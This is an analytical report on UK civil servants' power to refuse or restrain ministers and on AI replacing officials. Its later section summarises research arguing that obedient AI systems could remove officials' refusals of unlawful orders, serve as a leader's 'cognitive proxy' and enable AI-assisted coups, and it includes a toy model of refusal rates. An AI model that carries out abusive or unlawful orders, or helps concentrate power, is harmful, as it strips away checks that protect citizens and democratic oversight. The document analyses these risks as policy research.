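| It clearly breaks international law, but domestic law allows it | Advise against it | Carry it out |

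The written direction is the most developed of these procedures. The permanent secretary, the official in charge of a department, is usually also its accounting officer and answers to Parliament for how it spends money. Spending must be authorised by Parliament, proper, good value and feasible. If a plan fails any of these tests, the accounting officer must ask the minister for a direction to proceed, and a minister who gives one takes responsibility for the decision (Institute for Government). Since 2011 the government has normally published directions (UK government's *Ministerial Directions*).

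One of the first well-known directions concerned the Pergau dam in Malaysia. In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, who ran the overseas aid department, objected to paying £234 million towards it because he thought it a bad use of aid. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay. The payment went ahead, but the objection became public when the public spending watchdog investigated. Campaigners then went to court, and in 1994 the High Court held that the aid was unlawful. In April 2022 the Home Office's permanent secretary asked for a direction on the Rwanda scheme because he could not show that it would deter enough people to be worth the cost. Priti Patel, then home secretary, gave it the same week.

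Ministers gave 19 directions in 2020, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade, according to the Institute for Government. At least 14 concerned the pandemic (Prospect's *No minister*), when departments had to spend quickly with little evidence, so the increase is a poor measure of whether ministers had become more reckless.

Low numbers are just as hard to interpret. The Institute for Government says that ministers who hear that a policy is poor value or unworkable will normally choose something else, so a warning may work without a direction. But a permanent secretary might also have kept quiet. It is hard to tell which happened because the government, as it told MPs in 1999, kept no central record of formal dissent unless it led to a direction (Hansard (1999)).

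The other procedures are weaker. The Civil Service Commission can demand information about a complaint but has no power to cancel an order (*Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, section 9). If there is no time to complain, an official should obey and write down the objection immediately afterwards, unless obeying would clearly break the law.

Officials can draw public attention to a disagreement with ministers by resigning. In 2010 Munir Sheikh, the head of Canada's statistics agency, resigned after ministers replaced a compulsory census questionnaire with a voluntary one and implied that the agency supported the change. He said publicly that a voluntary survey could not substitute for a compulsory one. A later government restored the compulsory version. But British officials must keep their advice confidential even after they resign, so the public may learn only that they disagreed.

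### The Rwanda guidance in court

The 2024 case tested the rule on refusing unlawful orders. The Safety of Rwanda Act let ministers ignore interim orders from the European Court of Human Rights, and in April 2024 the Cabinet Office issued guidance that officials must then carry out the removal. The FDA, a union for senior officials, said this put its members in "an impossible position" (Dunton (2024), in *High Court rejects civil service union's Rwanda scheme challenge*). The code requires officials to "comply with the law", and the union argued that this includes international law.

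Mr Justice Chamberlain agreed with much of this argument. He held that ignoring such an order would clearly breach the European Convention, although ministers had suggested it might not. He also accepted that "the law" in the code generally includes international law, because the code does not exclude it and ministers had said it was included when they shortened the wording in 2006.

Chamberlain still ruled against the union. In the UK a treaty becomes part of domestic law only if Parliament incorporates it, and Parliament had not incorporated the duty to obey these orders. Ministers can almost never act without officials' help, so if officials had to refuse to help breach any treaty, every treaty would in practice bind ministers as if it were domestic law. The union had also conceded that officials would have to obey if an Act required the breach. Chamberlain saw no real difference between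 that case and one in which an Act lets a minister choose the breach.

The judgment came out on 5 July 2024, the day after Labour won the election, so no official had to choose. In the case, the government's barrister accepted that officials must disobey an instruction to defy a British court's order, because they would be personally liable. Chamberlain went further and held that they must refuse any clearly unlawful instruction, even if they face no personal penalty.

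### Servants of the government or guardians of the constitution?

Some constitutional lawyers want officials to do more than this. The House of Lords Constitution Committee has looked to the civil service as a safeguard against governments that threaten the constitution. *The Executive's Responsibility for the Constitution* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) suggests this may be wishful thinking. The best British example of officials acting as such a safeguard is from 2019. In *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, Yong (2025) retells a journalist's account of how Boris Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings discussed ignoring the Act that required Johnson to ask for a Brexit delay. They imagined barricading themselves in Downing Street until the police dragged them out. Helen MacNamara, a senior Cabinet Office official, told them that the police would not be on their side, saying, "We all work for the Queen."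 Johnson then sent the letter asking for the delay.

Yong, a public lawyer at Durham University, notes that the same account can support the opposite view. Senior officials had also reassured the Palace that the five-week prorogation was proper, and one of them defended keeping legal information about it from the Cabinet. Officials helped Johnson with the unlawful suspension but would not openly defy a statute. This is roughly what one would expect from the formal rules, which let ministers run a legal risk but not order a clear breach.

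The case for loyal service is also democratic. If officials could veto a policy because they thought it unconstitutional, unelected people whom voters could not remove would decide what a government may do. The constitutional scholar Vernon Bogdanor defends loyal service in a 2026 essay for Prospect. He compares an official to a barrister, who asks how best to present a client's case, whether or not the client is guilty. He also repeats a story that officials worried about Britain's secret collusion with Israel over Suez in 1956 asked the former prime minister Clement Attlee what to do, and he allegedly told them, "Go away and do as you're told."

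Bogdanor thinks loyal officials should speak up when they disagree with a minister. He thinks they are sometimes so eager to help a minister succeed that they don't warn strongly enough about practical difficulties, and he blames this for expensive failures such as the high-speed railway HS2. His ideal is Alan Brooke, the general who argued fiercely with Winston Churchill during the Second World War and said he would be no use once he pretended to agree. On this view, officials restrain ministers only by persuading them, and any further restraint comes from voters.

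An impartial civil service can restrain a minister who wants good advice, but not one who wants to weaken the next election. Civil Service World's *Civil service impartiality is not enough for legitimacy*, an opinion piece, accepts that officials should not choose which governments to serve. But it objects that some states have become authoritarian while keeping the forms of democracy, and that deciding when a government has stopped being legitimate takes judgement. A written duty to protect elections and the courts could help with that judgement, but British officials do not clearly have one. Yong predicts that they would cooperate with a government intent on dismantling democratic checks, and eventually capitulate.

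By contrast, Antonia Romeo, who became cabinet secretary in February 2026, has an objective that describes her as a "guardian of the constitution" (Stanley (2026), in *Civil Service Reform 28*). Stanley welcomes this but notes that a populist government could sack her on its first day. The objective is also a management target, so it does not change the law that Chamberlain applied.

### Politicisation in four countries

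Politicisation means choosing, promoting, rewarding or removing officials for political reasons instead of merit. A minister can politicise the service without favouring party supporters, for example by promoting only officials who never object.

The Canadian political scientist Peter Aucoin described a broader trend in 2012, which he called New Political Governance. He argued that constant media coverage, closer scrutiny and fiercer party competition were pushing governments in all four countries to do four things:

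- run the government as a permanent election campaign
- give political staff power of their own
- interfere in senior appointments
- expect officials to promote the government's policies with enthusiasm

He called the last of these "promiscuous" partisanship, because officials would be partisan for whichever party was in power. Loyal service under the Armstrong memorandum could easily turn into it, since both require officials to work energetically for every government. The difference is that loyal officials argue in private before a decision and stay factual in public after it.

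| | Who chooses the heads of departments? | How secure are they? |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | An independent commissioner, whom ministers can overrule only publicly | Fixed terms; the commissioner needs ministers' agreement to remove one |
| United Kingdom | Normally the prime minister, from candidates whom an independently chaired panel finds suitable | Usually five-year terms, but the prime minister can force one out |
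| Australia | The prime minister, after a report from the head of the prime minister's department | Terms of up to five years, which the prime minister can have cut short |
| Canada | The prime minister, with advice from the most senior official | No fixed protection |

Aucoin thought New Zealand was best placed to resist the trend, partly because of its independent commissioner. The country with the fewest formal vetoes therefore has the strongest protection for its top officials. A fixed term can be weak protection, as it has been in Australia. John Howard replaced six department heads when he took office in 1996. Three years later the defence secretary, Paul Barratt, went to court to keep his job. The judges held that he had a right to hear the reasons for his dismissal and reply, but that a minister's loss of trust in him was sufficient grounds to dismiss him. Insecure tenure may matter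 when officials have to report something unwelcome, such as doubts about the legality of Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme.

### The removals in London

Britain has moved towards the Australian pattern. Bogdanor writes that, by convention, cabinet secretaries kept the job until they retired. In 2020 Mark Sedwill left early, after reports that Johnson's team had forced him out. Within days of taking office in September 2022, Liz Truss's chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed Sir Tom Scholar, the permanent secretary of the Treasury. About two weeks later Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without an independent forecast. The price of government bonds fell sharply, and both he and Truss were soon out of office. Scholar might not have been able to change their minds, but other officials could see from his dismissal that they risked their own jobs by trying.

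Keir Starmer replaced two more top officials in 2026. Chris Wormald, whom Starmer had chosen as cabinet secretary, left in February after 14 months, having first learned from the newspapers that he would have to go. Thomas and Keenan, in *Keir Starmer's next cabinet secretary must learn the lessons*, call this the shortest tenure of any cabinet secretary. They think Wormald had failed to reform the civil service or lead it in public, but also that removing him during a political crisis, the Mandelson affair, weakened the office, because prime ministers need someone who can give them unwelcome advice.

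In April Starmer dismissed Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's permanent secretary, for not telling ministers about the recommendation against granting Mandelson vetting clearance. This case differs from Scholar's because, under the Armstrong memorandum, an official who deliberately withholds relevant information from a minister breaches a basic duty. If Starmer's account was complete, he was punishing a lack of candour. Robbins later received a six-figure settlement, but that does not show who was right. A rule against ever dismissing permanent secretaries would protect ineffective or secretive officials as well as brave ones.

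Opposition parties want to go further. Reform UK said in 2025 that it would give ministers more power to appoint and dismiss senior officials and replace permanent secretaries with people more sympathetic to its programme. One of its MPs, Danny Kruger, complains of a "mutinous bureaucracy" and says permanent officials hold the real power (Yong, in *The Civil Service*). The Conservatives are also considering more political control, since many of them think officials served them badly over Brexit. In *Relationship breakdown*, Rutter (2022) traces this resentment partly to the referendum. Many ministers who had supported leaving the EU distrusted official forecasts, and some came to see the service as a "Remainer blob" that was thwarting them.

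Their democratic argument has force, because voters who elect a government expect it to be able to act. Bogdanor concedes that in most democracies top officials change with the government. He replies that ministers who complain of obstruction sometimes had no clear priorities, and that they already have special advisers, political appointees who leave when the minister does. He regards secure tenure as the basis of neutrality, since officials who fear being sacked may not speak up. The comparison with other countries is also imperfect, because an American president who appoints loyalists still faces far more vetoes than a British prime minister. A prime minister who did the same would weaken one of the few checks left between elections.

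The Minister for the Civil Service already has the power under the 2010 Act to manage the civil service, including appointing and dismissing officials. In practice the minister delegates decisions on individual officials to the head of the service and the heads of departments (*Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*). Recruitment must still be fair, open and based on merit, so filling many posts with supporters would probably require Parliament to change the law.

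### Do merit-based civil services resist abuse?

There is good evidence for recruiting officials on merit, but less on whether officials can stop a government from abusing its power. In 2012, Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell compared 52 countries using a survey of experts on public administration. Countries that recruited officials on merit had less corruption, even after the researchers controlled for other explanations. Secure careers and high pay made no clear difference. This fits poorly with Bogdanor's emphasis on tenure, though the study measured corruption rather than officials' willingness to speak up. It also compared countries at a single point in time, so good government may have led to merit recruitment as well as resulted from it.

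A study of American states by Olle Folke, Shigeo Hirano and James Snyder (2011) has a stronger design because it uses the fact that states replaced political hiring with merit systems in different years. They compared how governing parties fared before and after each reform with how they fared in states that had not yet changed. Parties that could hand out government jobs were more likely to keep control of the legislature and other elected offices, especially if they had been in power for a long time. Merit recruitment therefore protected elections by removing this advantage, without any official having to refuse an order.

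Some evidence also supports ministers' complaints. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Career officials did not leave in greater numbers when the other party won the presidency. But overruns on contracts managed by officials who supported the losing party were about 8% larger than the average overrun. The study compared the same officials under different presidents, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the result, and the researchers think low morale is the likely cause. Officials evidently do not always work with "precisely the same energy" for every government, but the effect is modest and does not suggest organised resistance.

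None of these studies tested what officials do when an elected majority sets out to dismantle the checks on its power. In Hungary, one such case, Viktor Orbán's new majority passed a law in 2010 that let the government dismiss officials without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck it down the following year, but Parliament then allowed dismissal for "loss of confidence". British courts could not have struck down even the first law.

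## How much civil service work is the UK handing to AI?

The UK is handing AI a growing share of officials' drafting, searching and sorting, but people still make most of the decisions that affect the public. Ministers have announced far more than departments have put into use, and most estimates of the time saved come from asking staff. Officials can restrain ministers because ministers need them, so it matters which tasks AI takes over. Using AI to transcribe meetings does little to reduce officials' chances to object, but using it to choose which cases they see may reduce those chances more.

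### From Humphrey to Burnham

In January 2025 the government launched Humphrey, a set of AI tools named after the scheming permanent secretary in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, built them. Redbox summarised documents and drafted briefings, Minute transcribed meetings, Consult sorted replies to public consultations, and two other tools searched legislation and parliamentary debates.

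Two months later Keir Starmer announced a rule for the whole civil service that nobody should spend "substantive time" on a task that digital tools or AI could do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard" (quoted in de Minckwitz, *Can AI do it better?*). Taken literally, this is a demanding test that requires evidence about the quality of the work, but the trials that followed mainly measured time.

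Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the prime minister, promised a "wholesale digital transformation of the state" in a speech in January 2026. Soon afterwards, Dunlop, Worlidge and Keenan pointed out in *Antonia Romeo needs to reinvigorate the civil service* that the government had still not published its promised plan for the future workforce. Departments were therefore making big decisions about staff and skills without knowing what kind of service they were meant to become.

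Romeo, the cabinet secretary, has pushed hardest for AI since then. In June she told officials that every department was preparing a plan to adopt it and trying to build its own team of AI engineers (Markson, 2026, *‘Make it happen, make it better, make it count’*). She said new models would let officials "automate and augment" their work. The same month she told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that technology would radically change both of the service's jobs, helping ministers make policy and delivering public services. She was most concerned about whether the service was ready.

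The Burnham government's paper *Rewiring the State*, published in the summer, is mainly about moving powers from Whitehall to regional mayors. Ministers expect it to make the civil service "smaller and more strategic", and Burnham and Romeo agreed that it would be a major part of the service's future design (Dunton (2026), in *Romeo*). Any fall in staff numbers over the next few years could therefore come from devolution as well as automation.

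Romeo's published objectives changed early in November to include leading the adoption of AI (Hill's *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* (2026)). In a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November, she argued that AI could reduce bureaucracy and leave officials more time to deal with people and make decisions, provided there was proper oversight (UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*). Her examples were screening for some cancers and identifying people at risk of homelessness. Jess Sargeant of the think tank Demos, who attended, thought Romeo had identified the right problems but would need to go further than the solutions she offered (Demos' *Cabinet Secretary’s lecture on the future civil service* (2026)).

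### The Romeo review

Starmer commissioned a review of the civil service shortly before he left office, and Romeo is leading it. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office sets out terms of reference for civil service review*, lists what it will consider:

- the size, shape and structure of the service
- AI and technology as "enablers of delivery and transformation"
- skills, recruitment, pay and performance management
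- who is accountable to whom
- the service's core values and the Civil Service Code
- the statutory basis of the service

The review covers every department, at home and abroad. Romeo will consult the committees in both houses that deal with the constitution. The review should report "before summer 2027", and the government has promised to publish the result. An earlier Civil Service World article, *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings*, gave the date as early 2027.

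Romeo plans to keep the Code's four existing values and has considered adding "curiosity", according to *Curiosity and ‘crazy’ pay incentives* (Markson, 2026). The Code's statutory basis matters more than its values for restraining the government, because the prime minister can rewrite the Code but needs Parliament to change the Act behind it.

### What the tools do

The table gives one prominent example of each main use.

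| Use | System | Scale | Stage | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and summarising | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 20,000 officials in one trial | In everyday use in many departments | Checks the text and decides whether to send it |
| Analysing consultations | Consult | More than 50,000 responses to one review | In use on some consultations | Checks the themes and writes the advice |
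| Casework | Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews | A group of asylum caseworkers | Tested in a pilot | Decides the claim |
| Fraud detection | Model that scores requests for advances on Universal Credit | A benefit with about eight million recipients in 2025 | In use | Reviews the requests it flags |
| Agents that act | GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers | No national service when announced | Pilot announced in January 2026 | Depends on the final design |

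In 2025, the AI tool Consult grouped 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry, by theme. The government said this took about two hours and cost £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. It would have taken people far longer to read all the responses.

The Home Office tool summarises the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview. In an evaluation published in April 2025, the department estimated that the tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and staff removed them from the pilot. An asylum claim can depend on one detail or an apparent contradiction, so a caseworker who relies on a faulty summary may refuse someone in danger. Checking the whole transcript prevents this but uses up much of the time saved.

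The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which an official then reviews. In 2024 campaigners obtained an internal analysis in which the department had found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said a person always made the final decision. This protects claimants who are wrongly flagged, but they may already have waited longer for the money.

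In 2025 the UK government announced plans for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps for a user, such as finding a form and filling it in. In January 2026 it said that the AI company Anthropic would help build an assistant for jobseekers on GOV.UK, the government's website. An assistant that gives advice about jobs and training takes over some of a help desk's work, but it would replace an official's decision only if the government also let it approve or refuse something.

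### How much time do they save?

In the largest trial, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 officials for three months at the end of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to give the tool up. The time saved is uncertain because the trial had no control group and relied on officials' own estimates, which may leave out the time they spent correcting mistakes.

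The Department for Business and Trade was more cautious. It gave Copilot to 1,000 staff, mostly volunteers, over the same three months, and 72% of those who answered its survey were satisfied. Evaluators watched small groups of users and non-users do the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. Their data analysis was slower and less accurate. The evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive, although measuring this was not one of the study's main aims.

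Watching people work is better evidence than asking them how much time they saved, but the groups here were too small to give precise figures. According to Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, the department later studied a second tool, Redbox, and again found that it saved time on some tasks, such as research, while data analysis took longer.

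In January 2026 the DWP published an evaluation that compared Copilot users with colleagues who did not have it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Its design is stronger than the cross-government trial's and its estimate is about a quarter lower, but it still relied on what staff reported.

The broadest evidence comes from the 2025 Civil Service People Survey, which 343,961 people in 102 organisations answered. Across the service, 27% thought AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 57% in the science and technology department and 50% in the Treasury. The trial's 26 minutes a day comes to more than two hours over a five-day week. Both results can be right, because the trial gave everyone a licence while the survey included many people with little access to AI or little use for it.

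### The £45 billion claim

Ministers often say that digital technology could save £45 billion a year. The figure comes from a review of digital government that the science and technology department published in January 2025. It is an estimate of the possible gains from fully digitising the whole public sector, including the NHS and local councils, and it combines cash savings with higher productivity. If software saves a nurse an hour and she spends it with patients, for example, the public benefits but the Treasury has no more money.

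The civil service alone could not save anything close to £45 billion. In November 2026 the Conservatives claimed that cutting it to its 2016 size would save £9.6 billion (Head Topics' *Cabinet Secretary Demands Civil Service Cut Back to 2016 Size*). Even a cut that large would save only about a fifth of the £45 billion. The government plans to cut departments' back-office costs by 16% over five years and expects this to save more than £2.2 billion a year by 2030, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025).

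Staff numbers do not yet show AI replacing many civil servants. The service employed 384,000 people in June 2016 and 514,000 in December 2024, de Minckwitz writes. In November 2026, the Conservatives put the increase since 2016 at nearly 130,000 full-time posts, which suggests the total had changed little since December 2024. AI may still have let the same number of people do more work, and departments can automate tasks without cutting jobs.

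Ministers have let each department decide how many staff to employ within its budget. The Institute for Government prefers this to a headcount target, which can lead managers to cut whichever jobs are easiest to remove. But it also wants a workforce plan, which is still missing. Without one, departments may lose experienced staff before they know whether an AI tool can do those staff's work.

### When may a computer decide?

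Parliament let computers make some official decisions long before the current AI tools existed. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the secretary of state, as long as an official is responsible for operating it. The law is less certain elsewhere, because the Carltona principle treats an official's decision as the minister's, but the judges who set it out in 1943 were thinking of human officials.

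Data protection law also restricts automated decisions. It used to prohibit machines from making decisions alone if these had legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person had consented, a contract required it or another law allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to automate such decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest it.

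Tighter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. A department that wanted to use medical records to refuse a disability benefit automatically would need the claimant's explicit consent or specific legal authority, along with a substantial public interest.

These rules apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". An official who examines the evidence and often disagrees with the software is clearly involved, but one who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading the files probably isn't, even though a human name appears on each decision. Most real cases will fall in between.

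The Act lets ministers settle some of those cases by declaring in regulations whether certain kinds of decision have meaningful human involvement. Both houses must approve the regulations. A government with a majority could therefore treat a fairly light human check as sufficient, and the people affected would lose these safeguards. They could still use ordinary appeals or ask a court to review the decision.

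### What can outsiders find out?

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments to publish a description of any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. Each record should explain what the tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The government made the standard compulsory for departments in 2024 as a matter of policy, but no Act requires it, and a department that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

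Departments were slow to comply. By January 2025 they had published only 33 records, according to a March 2025 report on AI by the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending. They have published more since. The committee warned that slow progress on transparency could damage public trust. It also found that 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024, which makes it harder to supply AI tools with reliable data.

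The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023. It found that 37% had deployed AI, usually in only one or two ways, while 70% were piloting or planning it. Most departments did not yet have Copilot, so the survey is now a poor guide to how many officials use AI, but it still shows why a pilot should not be counted as a working service.

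The standard leaves out much everyday drafting, because a tool that improves a paragraph is not usually used to decide anything about the public. People may learn of such use only by accident. Head Topics reports that in 2026 the Mail on Sunday photographed a Downing Street aide on a train using ChatGPT to make one of Burnham's speeches more emotive.

### Which uses affect an official's chance to object?

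Some AI tools mostly save time. An official who finds the relevant guidance faster can still decide that it is wrong. Automatic transcription may even help an official who objects, because a full transcript makes it harder for a minister to deny having heard a warning. But officials could also become less willing to give warnings if they know they are being recorded.

Summaries are riskier because they affect what people know before they decide. If a tool shortens a briefing and drops an official's legal caveat, the minister may never see it. Consult sorts replies into themes, which works well for complaints that thousands of people share, but an official who reads only the themes cannot raise a legal flaw that just one reply pointed out. Hurried staff make the same mistakes without AI, so the human checks matter more than whether a department uses the tool.

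In casework and fraud detection, the software can shape both what an official sees and which cases reach them. A caseworker can reject the model's suggestion in one case but may not notice that it treats a whole group unfairly. The DWP found the differences in its fraud model by analysing the results as a whole, which no individual reviewer could have done. Such analysis can reveal unfair treatment that would stay hidden among thousands of human decisions, but the department has to carry it out and somebody has to act on the result.

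An agent that could approve payments or refuse applications would go further, since its decisions could take effect without an official handling the case. The permanent secretary could still demand a written direction before spending money on a wasteful scheme. But permanent secretaries rely on their staff to notice that a scheme is failing, and fewer staff would be in a position to do so.

Ministers also want to remove some of the steps at which officials can object. Shortly before Starmer left office, Jones complained of "too many layers of sign off" and of too many people with a right to an opinion (Cabinet Office's *Remaking the state*). An official who has to approve a decision has a chance to question it, though many of those layers may only cause delay. Ministers are working with Romeo to use AI to find reporting and consultation duties that they consider disproportionate (Global Government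 Forum's *UK government sets out details of ‘fundamental review’ of civil service performance*). AI would then help ministers decide which checks to remove, including some that give people outside government a say.

Burnham has said humans must always keep control of AI, but he was talking about the most advanced systems and the danger that they might improve themselves (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). He did not say how closely an official must check a benefit claim or a briefing. A revised Civil Service Code could set such rules, for example by making officials responsible for checking AI-drafted advice before it reaches a minister.

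## Are low-veto democracies more exposed when AI replaces officials?

Low-veto democracies are probably more exposed, but by less than their small number of formal vetoes suggests. A British government with a majority faces few legal obstacles, so it has more to gain than most if it no longer needs officials who might object. But British officials rarely refuse orders, and formal vetoes in other countries also work only if people respect them. No democracy has yet replaced enough officials with AI to test this directly. The nearest evidence comes from South Korea's brief period of martial law, two welfare scandals and experiments on how AI models respond to improper orders.

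### The argument and where it comes from

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a low-veto democracy, restraint on the government comes mostly from people who hold back or object, including officials.
2. AI removes many of the officials who could object.
3. AI does much less to weaken formal vetoes, such as those of a second chamber or a constitutional court.
4. Automation therefore costs a low-veto democracy more of its restraint than it costs other democracies.

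The idea that AI removes people who could object comes mainly from writers on the United States. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that the real limit on American presidents has always been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, who may delay, misread or quietly resist instructions. An AI model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his preferences and supply an opinion on questions he had never considered. Rozenshtein calls this a "cognitive proxy" and thinks it needs little more than today's technology.

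*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI, lists reasons why human officials resist illegal orders. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse, a later government might prosecute them if they obey, and they have their own moral and political beliefs. AI systems have none of these incentives unless someone designs in a substitute. They also do not leak information by default, whereas people exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison by speaking up.

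*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and warns that a workforce of AI systems could be loyal to a single person. But the warning concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, which the systems of 2025 were far from doing.

None of these writers compares low-veto democracies with others. A column in Prospect argues that the UK is more vulnerable than the United States to a government like Donald Trump's, because the American states act as "political fire doors" and Britain has almost none. British ministers could also use statutory instruments to do much of what Trump has tried to do by executive order. The column does not discuss AI, but if its account is right, Britain would have few other safeguards once its officials' restraint was gone.

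### A toy model

A simple calculation makes the argument more precise. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk in any real country. The chance that an abusive order succeeds is

P = (1 − b)ᵛ × (1 − r)ⁿ

The order faces v formal vetoes, each with a chance b of blocking it. The government needs n officials to carry it out, each with a chance r of refusing. A single veto or refusal stops it.

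Suppose the government needs 20 officials to cooperate and each independently refuses 5% of the time. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If AI that always obeys replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.95², or about 90%. The table adds the formal vetoes and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | One veto that blocks 10% of the time | Three vetoes that each block 30% of the time |
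|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 32% → 81% | 12% → 31% |
| Officials refuse only 1% of the time | 74% → 88% | 28% → 34% |
| Officials' refusals are partly correlated | 50% → 81% | 19% → 31% |
| Automation also halves each veto's chance of blocking | 32% → 86% | 12% → 55% |

In the basic case, automation multiplies an abusive order's chance of success by about 2.5 in both countries, but that chance rises by 49 percentage points in the low-veto country and only 19 in the other. The rise in points matters more than the ratio because it gives the number of extra abusive orders that would succeed out of every hundred attempts.

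The basic case assumes that officials decide independently, although they share training, legal advice and gossip. Suppose that half of all abusive orders look acceptable to everyone, and that each official refuses the other half 10% of the time. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but 20 officials now let through 56% of abusive orders instead of 36%, because their refusals fall on the same orders. Automation then removes less protection, because the officials provided less to begin with. If all the officials always made the same choice, replacing 18 of them would not change how many abusive orders get through.

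AI refusals may be even more closely correlated than officials' refusals, because a department could run thousands of copies of one model. To match 18 officials who each independently have a 5% chance of refusing an order, that model would have to refuse about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The choice of model could matter more than the number of officials who remain, because a model that always refused such orders would restrain the government better than the officials did, and one that always obeyed would not restrain it at all.

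Among other things, the model leaves out that a minister whose official refuses can often find another who will cooperate, and that a government that expects to succeed may try more often. It also treats vetoes and officials as separate barriers, which they were not in South Korea.

### Martial law in Seoul

At 10:28 pm on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea. Unlike a low-veto democracy, South Korea has strong formal checks on its president. The National Assembly can vote to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court can remove an impeached president. According to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers were sent in around midnight. Some lawmakers climbed the walls to get inside. Just Security reports that the Assembly, where the opposition had a majority,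 passed a resolution against martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration. Yoon's Cabinet then lifted martial law. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the court removed him the following April.

Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the country's formal institutions. They were essential, but the Assembly's veto would have been useless if its members had not reached the chamber. Soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, and some resisted, according to I-CONnect. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* reports that the troops hesitated in front of citizens who blocked them with bare hands. In 1952 the Assembly had also voted to end martial law, but the president ignored the vote.

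This weakens the claim that AI leaves formal vetoes largely intact. If obedient machines had guarded the doors in 2024, the lawmakers might never have voted. But the veto also helped reluctant soldiers, who had to hesitate for only a few hours before the Assembly gave them a lawful reason to leave. A British government with a loyal majority would not face such a hostile vote, so reluctant officials would have to hold out much longer.

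Some South Korean officials obeyed. In December 2025 the Constitutional Court removed the national police chief for trying to stop lawmakers from reaching the chamber (Newsday, 2025). Yoon also had an aide draft press guidance that falsely defended the decree. A lower court acquitted him over this, reasoning that aides had to carry out such an instruction. The Seoul High Court disagreed in April 2026, holding that officials need not follow "unlawful or unjust instructions", according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. That goes further than the British rule, which lets officials refuse only a clear breach of domestic law. The Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence in July, while Yoon was still appealing a life sentence for rebellion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*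 (2026).

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Two welfare scandals show what can happen when software takes over part of officials' work, and both happened in countries with more checks than Britain.

From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software, with little human checking, to compare the earnings welfare claimants had reported with their tax records. Officials had previously done more to check mismatches before demanding money. The software spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, so people with irregular work appeared to have hidden earnings, and they had to prove that they owed nothing. The government abandoned the method in 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then the scheme had wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people.

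Officials objected to the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before it began, that it might not be lawful without new legislation. A royal commission found in 2023 that the proposal sent to Cabinet left this problem out. Some front-line staff also complained. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. Australia's Senate is a strong veto point, but it had no bill to reject because the department claimed existing law was enough. If ministers had followed the early advice and asked for new legislation, the Senate could have blocked it.

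The Netherlands is one of Lijphart's consensus democracies, with coalition governments and a second chamber. Over more than a decade, its tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole childcare allowances, often because of small mistakes. For part of that time, the authority used a model trained on past cases to help choose which claims to check, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in a 2017 memo that it was acting unlawfully and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on the memo. The highest administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule until 2019. Mark Rutte's coalition resigned over the affair in January 2021 and returned to office after the next election.

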